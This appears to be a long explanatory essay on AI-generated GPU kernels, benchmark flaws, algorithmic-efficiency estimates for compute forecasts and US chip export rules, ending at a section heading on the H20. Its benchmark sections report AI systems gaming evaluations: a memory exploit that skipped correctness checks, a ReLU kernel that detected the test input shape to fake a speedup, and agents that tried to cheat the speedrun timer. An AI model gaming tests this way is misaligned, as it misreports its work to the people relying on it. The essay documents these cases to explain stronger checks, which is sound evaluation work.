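People still do much of the work of setting up and guiding the agents that write kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest entry in which engineers built the tests, set the rules for accepting a kernel, and switched between GPT and Claude models when progress stalled. The agents wrote the candidate kernels, interpreted measurements and suggested further experiments.

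### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

In May 2025, Google announced AlphaEvolve, which uses this kind of loop with Gemini models. Google applied it to a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini on the company's own chips. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to pick the tile size. The search couldn't make the results wrong, because it changed only how the kernel divides the work.

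The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, this implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time. The engineers collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users and kept half of them for the final test, so the rule was not just tuned to the shapes used to develop it.

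AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster for one model that Google serves on GPUs. Human experts confirmed that the faster kernel was correct for all possible inputs. A third change, a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centres.

The saving in engineering time may matter more than the 1%. The white paper says that tuning the Gemini kernel took days instead of several months, while the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says days instead of weeks. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that writes kernels for training and serving the company's recommendation models, including on Meta's own chips. It reports that development time fell from weeks to hours, with performance competitive with experts' kernels. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that algorithms optimised by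 AlphaEvolve were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

### Speedups that disappear on inspection

Not all reported speedups are real. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI said that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders could not reproduce the results, and according to the newsletter Import AI (2025), one of them found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. Sakana AI then admitted that a memory exploit had let some kernels avoid the correctness check (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

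Similar problems affected KernelBench, the standard test of kernel writing, which Stanford researchers released in 2025. It contains 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 whole models. For each program, an AI model has to write faster kernels that produce the same output. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing but pass because of how the test reuses memory. If a new kernel's output is assigned to the block of memory where the original program has just left the right answer, the test finds that answer and passes the kernel.

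Other kernels exploit the choice of test inputs. KernelBench used random numbers between 0 and 1, which the ReLU operation leaves unchanged because it only replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input untouched, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) catches such kernels by also testing them with inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

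The baseline had an even bigger problem. By default, PyTorch multiplied 32-bit matrices without the Tensor Cores, although a single setting turns them on, with a small loss of precision. A kernel could therefore look fast just by using the Tensor Cores. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch. With the setting turned on and the additional inputs, they averaged only 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. On chains of operations, nearly all of the drop came from changing the baseline. The models had five separate attempts at each task and no feedback, so these results are weak evidence of what an agent can do with the full loop.

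A test's error tolerance can also be too loose. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes a softmax task with rows of 393,216 entries. The entries in each row must add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, but the test accepted errors of up to 0.01. A kernel that output only zeros would therefore have passed. One kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output scored a speedup of 283 times. Another scored a more plausible 1.74 times and was the team's best result for two days, until they noticed that its rows added up to 384.

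### Scores from late 2026

Recent agents beat many human-written kernels in tests with stronger checks. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked an agent, mainly running Anthropic's Fable 5.1, to write a kernel for the B200 at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one, without looking at the existing code. They gave it little other instruction, and it had to build its own tests. Chen and colleagues then ran their own checks and timings. The agent's kernels were faster than open-source libraries on eight of ten operations.

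*ForgeKernel* (2026) tests a specialised system on several benchmarks, and *KernelShift* (2026) tests coding agents on kernels for Arm CPUs rather than GPUs. In the table, numbers above 1 mean the AI's kernel was faster.

| Study | Compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| *ForgeKernel* | The baseline of SOL-ExecBench, a B200 benchmark | 5.54 |
| *KernelShift* | ncnn, a general-purpose library | up to 2.74 |
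| *KernelShift* | Arm's specialised kernels | up to 0.70 |
| Chen and colleagues | Library kernel for Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention | 2.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | FlashAttention-4, backward pass | 1.14 |
| Chen and colleagues | FlashAttention-4, forward pass | 0.77 |

An AI's score depends at least as much on what its kernels are compared with as on the AI itself. ForgeKernel's score of 5.54 is much higher than the others, but its kernels were mostly on par with expert ones, which is still impressive. Across 22 configurations, they matched or beat the expert kernels in 18 and came within 1% in three more. *D2K-Bench* (2026), which gives models an expert's design to implement, uses the first correct kernel from Fable 5 as its baseline. The experts' own kernels are 2.33 times as fast as this baseline. GPT-6 Astra did best among the models.

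In tests by Chen and colleagues, a kernel from NVIDIA's AVO agent beat even FlashAttention-4's forward pass, running 1.18 times as fast. AVO could consult FlashAttention-4's source code. Chen and colleagues' own agent had an advantage over the libraries because it wrote a separate kernel for each input size, while a library has to handle many sizes.

### From a kernel to a whole model

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of a model's running time such kernels could affect. In transformers (the design behind current language models), matrix products and attention already used highly tuned libraries. The remaining operations that a new kernel could speed up took 8.9–16.8% of the running time. Even if those operations took no time, the model would run at most 1.2 times as fast.

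The projected realistic saving of 1.3–2.5% seems to use the success rate and median speedup from tests on recommendation models, where there is more room to speed up kernels. In the general tests, GPT-5.6 produced a verified speedup on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. Those results imply a saving of only 0.7–1.3%.

This may be too pessimistic for the best systems, because it assumes AI cannot improve matrix products or attention. AlphaEvolve improved both, but its result for Gemini was also about 1%. To make scores more informative, *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes its tasks from production systems and weights each by its share of running time.

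### What agents add to the speedrun

To test agents on a wider part of AI research than kernel writing, METR compared them with human contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun in July 2026. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the agent would achieve more than the experts.

To estimate how much human work an improvement takes, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. These took 142 hours in total and shortened the run by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR combined this with an AI system's estimates for the other records and arrived at 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in labour.

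Six models then tried to improve the record from March 2026, with 32 H100s each and budgets of up to about $10,000. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 improved the record most, by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Human contestants would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

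The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR considers its setup inefficient. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons much, because the agents had largely run out of improvements. The contest's maintainer would accept only 50–60% of the speedup from the two best models and described most of their changes as "fiddling with knobs". One exception was a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. In early trials, agents tried to cheat, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files they couldn't edit.

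Agents had already improved a lot. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) found that models struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints. By April 2026, the official list credited four records to AI agents working with people. METR rated the agents' ideas as shallow to moderate, though one agent had noticed that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR's horizons are probably out of date too, since Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than any model it tested. The horizons also don't measure how much faster people work with an agent's help.

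### Fewer multiplications

Most of these kernels do the same arithmetic faster, but AI has also found ways to multiply matrices with less arithmetic. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969. This method is unrelated to the faster Gemini kernel. It is also of little direct use for language models, because they use real numbers and each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

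A far more general result followed in November 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Decades of earlier work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Outside researchers have since re-proved that OpenAI's faster method works. An exponent of 9/4 means that the number of operations for multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25 with the best possible method, compared with n³ for the ordinary one. For n = 8,192, n³ is about 860 times as large as n^2.25. But the exponent describes only how the work grows for very large matrices and leaves out a constant factor, which could easily exceed 860. Earlier methods with low exponents had constants far too large for practical use.

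Memory would limit the benefit even if the constant were small. For matrices of this size, an H100 needs about nine times as long for the arithmetic as for moving the data, so even removing all the arithmetic would make the multiplication only about nine times as fast. Text generation for a single user would hardly speed up, because memory already limits it. The exponent alone is therefore no reason to expect cheaper training or serving.

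### Can the gains feed on themselves?

Import AI argued in 2025 for a feedback loop in which smarter systems would design better kernels, making their successors cheaper and quicker to train. AlphaEvolve, which is based on Gemini, completed one cycle of this loop by shortening Gemini's training by 1%. Whether further cycles add up to sustained growth depends on how much room for improvement is left.

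A company at 40% utilisation, with a practical maximum of 85%, can speed up its computation by at most a factor of 2.1. If each generation of AI closes half of the remaining gap, utilisation rises to 62.5%, then 73.8%, then 79.4%, giving diminishing speedups of 1.56, 1.18 and 1.08 times. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year, so the entire gain equals less than six months of that growth. New chips and number formats raise the maximum speed, and AI can help engineers reach it sooner, but sustained growth would then depend on the hardware.

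Operation-saving research has no such nearby ceiling. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose also that the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, so research speeds up in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before, but the work goes 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes:

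| r | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 1 year |
| 1.07 | 10 months |
| 2.52 | 5 days |

Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a central estimate of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It compares the growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold per year, with the growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure relies partly on the falling price of running models, and some of that fall comes from better serving software. If limited gains of this kind made up more than about 7% of efficiency's yearly growth rate, r for the remaining research would fall below 1, assuming the same research effort.

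The speedrun gives more reason for optimism. According to METR, the labour needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, whereas diminishing returns would have made it rise. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay this steady over a wider range.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that efficiency is still very far from its limit, because language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as humans do. That would leave room for about 17 doublings of efficiency, compared with one from better GPU utilisation. But researchers may not be able to find these improvements quickly.

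An r above 1 is also not enough if people still have to do some of the research, because their work would become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore adds a second condition, that AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of its simulations, though the paper warns against reading this as a probability.

Its model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this, along with limited training data, as something that could slow progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on how well additional thinking can replace experiments. If it replaces them poorly, a fixed number of chips limits what even an unlimited number of AI researchers can achieve. Kernel research largely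 avoids this problem because testing a kernel takes little compute, but new training methods need training runs, and small runs don't always predict what will work in large models. One speedrun contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", but the contestant was working on a model that trains in under two minutes.

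## What efficiency gains mean for forecasts based on compute

Forecasters usually combine the gains from kernels, pipeline schedules and training methods into a single number, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and multiply it by the growth in physical compute. Whether that number includes faster kernels depends on how researchers measured it, and the most widely used estimate leaves them out.

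### From compute to a forecast

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources that go into its training. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which goes by the name Chinchilla, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers find the other constants by experiment. If a developer splits compute well between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls roughly as C^(−0.154), where C is the training compute in FLOP. Doubling the compute then lowers it by about 10%.

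A forecast replaces C with effective compute:

effective compute after t years = C₀ × (g × a)^t.

Here C₀ is the compute of today's largest training runs, and g and a are the yearly growth factors of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts g at about 5 and a at 2 to 6. With g = 5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which lowers the reducible loss by about a third, compared with 22% from growth in physical compute alone. Forecasters must then relate loss or effective compute to abilities such as programming, which adds more uncertainty.

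A faster kernel raises utilisation, which is part of physical compute, so it increases g and not a. A forecaster who estimates g from the FLOP performed in past training runs has already counted the faster kernels, but one who starts from the number of chips has to assume a level of utilisation.

### The 8-month halving time

The usual value of a, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on standard text datasets. In the scaling law, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, and fitted the growth rates to the data. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add. If the parameters and tokens needed for a given loss each halved every 17 months, the compute would halve every 8.5 months.

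The study estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7 times per year (roughly 1.8 to 6.3). *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, the study's first author, reports that a later calculation with updated data gave a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times per year.

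The fit uses only each model's loss, date, parameters and tokens. If a developer had used FlashAttention to train one of the 231 models in half the time, that model's entry would be the same. Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention among their examples of algorithmic improvements, but it could affect their result only indirectly, for instance by making it practical to use longer texts. The 8-month figure therefore measures gains that save operations.

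The fit also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how this can distort the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with better algorithms use less data because they need less, the fit overestimates progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

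Some evidence supports the second case. In controlled experiments, the exponent β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The method divides the yearly improvement by this exponent, so if β is nine times too small, the growth rate is nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate this way would reduce it from a factor of 2.7 per year to about 1.1. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, because the exponents could differ for other reasons, such as the range of model sizes in the data. In the essay, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

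The assumption of equal algorithms is wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, shared progress and developer from the efficiency of individual models. On mathematics, the remaining difference between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles was equivalent to a 186-fold difference in compute, though some developers may have trained specifically for mathematics.

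### Two changes behind most of the trend

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide how much compute each algorithm gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern Transformer, replaced its parts with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The combined gain, including the switch to the Transformer itself, was a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7.

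Adding published estimates for MoE designs, better data and tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens) raises this to about 76. Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to changes whose benefit grows with compute. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to Transformers. In small experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the scale of 2023 training runs, about 10²² FLOP, gives a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers.

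The other change was in how developers divided compute between parameters and text. Under a rule from 2020, they had made their models too large for the amount of text. The Chinchilla law corrected this, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the same scale.

The whole reconstruction comes to 3,360, or about 2.1 per year. The two scale-dependent changes multiply to 1,309, and everything else to 2.6. Since these are factors, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

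ln 1,309 / ln 3,360 = 7.18 / 8.12 = 88%.

The total is much less certain than the finding that scale matters. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Works that cite earlier versions of the study also give different totals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 6,930, and Ho's essay gives over 20,000 for runs of 10²³ FLOP. The two changes still explained most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%.

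Another experiment found slower progress at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and text collections of different years. From 2019 to 2025, efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP rose by a factor of 1.57 per year. Over the whole period, better data alone raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods raised it by a factor of 3.7. These figures are based on easy benchmarks rather than loss, and small models may benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones do.

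### The reference model changes the forecast

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model is the reference. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.15) for Transformers, where C is training compute and both exponents are invented. If a developer trains the same Transformer design with 1,000 times as much compute, its reducible loss falls to 35% of the old value. An LSTM would need 31,600 times as much compute for the same improvement. Algorithms therefore seem to have become 31.6 times more efficient relative to LSTMs, even though nobody has changed the algorithm.

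This causes no error if the forecaster also uses the LSTM's scaling law, because 31,600^(−0.10) is again 35%. But with the Transformer's law, the same effective compute gives 21%, which is far too optimistic. The growth rate and the scaling law must therefore be based on the same reference architecture.

In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of ever larger MoE Transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't improve compared with dense Transformers. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the exponents differed between designs or changed over time. These predicted the data almost as well as their main formula, so the historical data can't show how much of the progress depended on scale.

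The question matters most for forecasts in which growth in physical compute slows or stops. Many such forecasts keep *a* at 3. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the measured gain would disappear along with the growth in compute. The factor of 2.6 that doesn't depend on scale amounts to only 9% a year.

That is probably too pessimistic for current models. The study ends in 2023, leaves out reasoning and other post-training, and doesn't test better data. Ho points out that abilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, an improvement that can't come from scale-dependent algorithms. Ho's own guess for all training, including post-training, is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

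### Catching up is faster than leading

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a still higher estimate. Scher combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. In the median fit, compute fell by a factor of 16 per year. A weighted average gave a factor of 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

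The lines are very noisy because a few models determine each one, and their factors range from 2 to 30,000 per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method as a check and found factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but described the method as quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

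Even a precise version of this estimate would measure how quickly developers can reproduce an existing ability, which is different from a. These developers know the goal is achievable, and they can train on text from the stronger model. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute for the teacher. The developer of the world's best model has no better model to learn from. Scher's figures also include reasoning models, which need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute to answer each question.

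*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for estimating when people will be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, which is the paper's question. That rate would be a serious overestimate for predicting the best model of 2028. Multiplying the top of the range by the growth in physical compute would give a 300-fold yearly rise in effective compute.

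| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | FLOP for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all changes | The same, compared with LSTMs at the scale of each year's notable models | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without scale-dependent changes | Gains available at any scale | 1.09 |
| Patel and Han | FLOP for a fixed benchmark score in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
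| Scher | FLOP to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

The yearly factor of 2.5 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four estimates, including the 1.09. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the paper's uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself, more than all the other inputs combined.

### A factor of 2 or 20 from systems work

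None of the training estimates in the table shows the size of the contribution from faster kernels, schedules and communication. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes guesses a factor of 20 for a slapdash first implementation, and adds that a factor of 3 might be left even many months later. A critic in the comments puts the gain at about a factor of 2, because the utilisation of large training runs has barely changed.

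The table adds figures from earlier sections to the critic's list. The entries for Megatron-LM, PaLM, MegaScale and Llama 4 come only from the critic's comment, and the critic says an AI system wrote most of it. These entries are less reliable than the figures Meta and DeepSeek published about their own runs.

| Year | Model or training system | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 XL (estimated) | 32 TPU v3 | 11–22% |
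| 2019 | Megatron-LM | 1 V100 | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| 2024 | MegaScale | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | about 32,000 H100s | 39% |
| 2026 | BaGuaLu-2 (average) | 128–12,288 GPUs | 33% |

Utilisation rose by a factor of 1.8 from Megatron-LM to MegaScale. It has shown no upward trend since 2022, and the most recent figures are below PaLM's. The models differ too much for a precise comparison, because MoE models are harder to run efficiently and some of these runs did part of their arithmetic in FP8.

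Utilisation can stay flat even when engineers make large improvements. On the H100, FlashAttention-3 was more than twice as fast as FlashAttention-2, but it reached only about the same share of the chip's peak throughput as FlashAttention-2 had on the A100.

Byrnes and the critic largely agree about this. The critic writes that most optimisation of large runs only offsets growing communication overhead, and Byrnes accepted the utilisation figures when revising the post. The factor of 20 compares a first version with an optimised one on the same hardware, while the factor of 2 compares optimised runs from different years, each on the hardware of its time.

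The second comparison is the relevant one for forecasts, because their compute figures already include newer chips and larger clusters. A factor of 2 over five years is 2^(1/5), or 1.15 per year. Two other rough estimates are similar. Gundlach's factor of 2.25 for GPT-2 between 2019 and 2024 is 1.18 per year, although corrected inputs allow up to about 1.3. Byrnes suggests splitting the 600-fold drop in cost between the original GPT-2 and a later reproduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 8 for better data and 2.5 for optimisation. Over seven years, the optimisation factor is 1.14 per year.

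The factor of 2 gained from utilisation is small compared with other trends. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies physical compute by 3,125, and threefold annual growth multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 243. The 3,125 already includes the gain from utilisation, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for 9% of the growth in physical compute and 5% of the growth in effective compute. Utilisation also has a ceiling, so it can't keep growing for long.

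Patel and Han, like Gundlach, argue that such work matters mainly because it allows larger training runs, a benefit that can't be seen in a utilisation series.

### Counting the same gain twice

Forecasters can easily count the benefit of systems work twice, once as physical compute and once as algorithmic efficiency. Byrnes gives the example of a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company doubles its chips, its useful compute also doubles once utilisation recovers. The engineers could fairly say that they made training 1.5 times as efficient, but a forecaster who counts this as algorithmic progress and multiplies it by the growth in compute gets a factor of 3 instead of 2.

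Byrnes suspects that an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes gains of this kind. In 2025 Amodei guessed that improvements were worth a factor of about 4 per year, and his description of them included running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Byrnes, who has never trained a large language model, infers this from the wording. Still, it is unclear how much of that factor a forecaster could safely multiply by the growth in physical compute.

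Counting the gain from a new number format twice causes a larger error. Suppose a company gets 156 TFLOP/s from each A100 in BF16, half the chip's peak of 312. It then moves to H100s and trains mostly in FP8 at 600 TFLOP/s per chip, so each chip does 3.8 times as much work. There are two correct ways to divide this gain between hardware and software, and one wrong way that looks plausible.

| Method | Hardware factor | Software factor | Product |
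|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the format in use | 1,979 / 312 = 6.3 | 30% / 50% = 0.61 | 3.8 |
| BF16 peak for both chips | 989 / 312 = 3.2 | 61% / 50% = 1.21 | 3.8 |
| FP8 peak for hardware, BF16 peak for software | 6.3 | 1.21 | 7.7 |

The last row overstates the gain by a factor of 2, which is the ratio of the H100's FP8 peak to its BF16 peak. This error can arise without anyone making an obvious mistake if one research group tracks the fastest speed on each data sheet, another tracks utilisation against the BF16 peak, and a forecaster multiplies their trends.

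NVIDIA introduced FP8 with the H100 generation and FP4 with the next one, about two years later. If training moved to each new format as it arrived, counting the change twice would inflate growth by a factor of 2 every two years, or 1.4 per year. That is considerably more than the real gain from utilisation. A trend that includes these format changes also can't continue much longer, because going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two more halvings.

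The safest approach is to count the FLOP that training runs actually performed, whatever the numerical format, and combine that count with an efficiency estimate also based on FLOP, such as Ho and colleagues'. Utilisation and precision are then counted only once, through the number of operations completed. Any loss of quality from a less precise format appears as slightly slower algorithmic progress.

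### If systems work stopped

A forecaster who expects systems work to stop should lower their projection for growth in physical compute. They should leave an estimate like Ho and colleagues' unchanged, because it never included systems work. How much to lower the projection depends on what would happen to utilisation on new hardware without that work.

In the table, physical compute currently grows by a factor of 5 per year, including a factor of 1.15 from rising utilisation, and algorithms contribute a further factor of 3. The last row assumes that utilisation halves every two years as new chips arrive. FlashAttention-2's utilisation roughly halved when it moved from the A100 to the H100, though the drop for a whole training run might be smaller or larger.

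| Assumption | Physical compute, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5.0 | 15 | 2.6 years |
| Utilisation stops rising | 4.4 | 13 | 2.7 years |
| Utilisation halves every two years | 3.1 | 9.2 | 3.1 years |

If engineers stopped optimising software, the forecast would be delayed by nearly seven months, and longer-range forecasts by more, because utilisation would fall without their work. Removing only the factor of 1.15 leaves out that fall, so it underestimates the delay at less than two months.

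Some software would not run on new chips at all, as happened with FlashAttention-3 on Blackwell. If developers had to keep buying old chips, they would lose the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured, and the same spending would raise physical compute by a factor of about 2.9 per year, close to the last row of the table. The table may also be too optimistic in holding algorithmic progress at 3, because scale-dependent gains would slow down along with compute.

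A forecaster can't account for every consequence by lowering the growth rate. Without further work on pipelines, communication and recovery from failures, a developer might own ten times as many chips and still be unable to use them all to train one model. The forecaster would then have to cap the size of a single training run and treat the remaining chips as capacity for experiments and serving users.

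## Which chip properties US export rules restrict

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, has to define the restricted chips by properties an exporter can check, such as arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth or the speed of links to other chips. Each property is the bottleneck for different work, so the choice of property determines what Chinese companies can still do well. The Bureau has changed which properties it uses several times, and NVIDIA has repeatedly designed chips that fall just under the thresholds.

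### October 2022: fast arithmetic combined with fast links

The first rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory. Exporting such a chip to China required a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse.

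NVIDIA's A100 narrowly met both conditions. It does 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a score of 4,992, and its NVLink carries exactly 600 GB/s. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 (989 TFLOP/s × 16 bits) and FP8 (1,979 TFLOP/s × 8 bits).

Lowering either property was enough to escape the rule, and NVIDIA lowered the link speed. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. The H800's connection to the rest of its server added 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s. The H800's arithmetic score was still more than three times the threshold.

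Regulators presumably meant the joint threshold to restrict chips suited to large clusters, but it did not restrict InfiniBand, the slowest link in such a cluster. An InfiniBand card carries 50 GB/s in each direction, far below the limit. DeepSeek's engineers also found ways to train efficiently with the slower NVLink.

### October 2023: arithmetic alone

A year later, the Bureau dropped the link condition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by a trade law firm, describes the new rule as an attempt to close loopholes. It took effect on 17 November 2023 and uses two measures:

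- Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per operation. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so this is close to the older score. The speed is the one for ordinary matrices, without the gain from skipping zeros.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors.

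For chips designed for data centres, the strictest tier begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could send lower-tier chips to China if they notified the Bureau first and it did not object.

The density test stops chipmakers from selling the same computing power in smaller pieces. If NVIDIA had cut the A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of only 1,664. But the density would have stayed at about 6, so all three would have been in the strictest tier.

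The A800 and H800 now needed licences because NVIDIA had left their arithmetic speed almost unchanged. For its next China chip, the H20, NVIDIA reduced arithmetic speed instead. The H20 performs 148 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its density is 2.9 over an area of about 814 square millimetres, just under the 3.2 threshold. The 2023 rule did not limit links or memory, so the H20 kept the H100's full NVLink speed and got faster memory than the H100.

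### Memory and the H20

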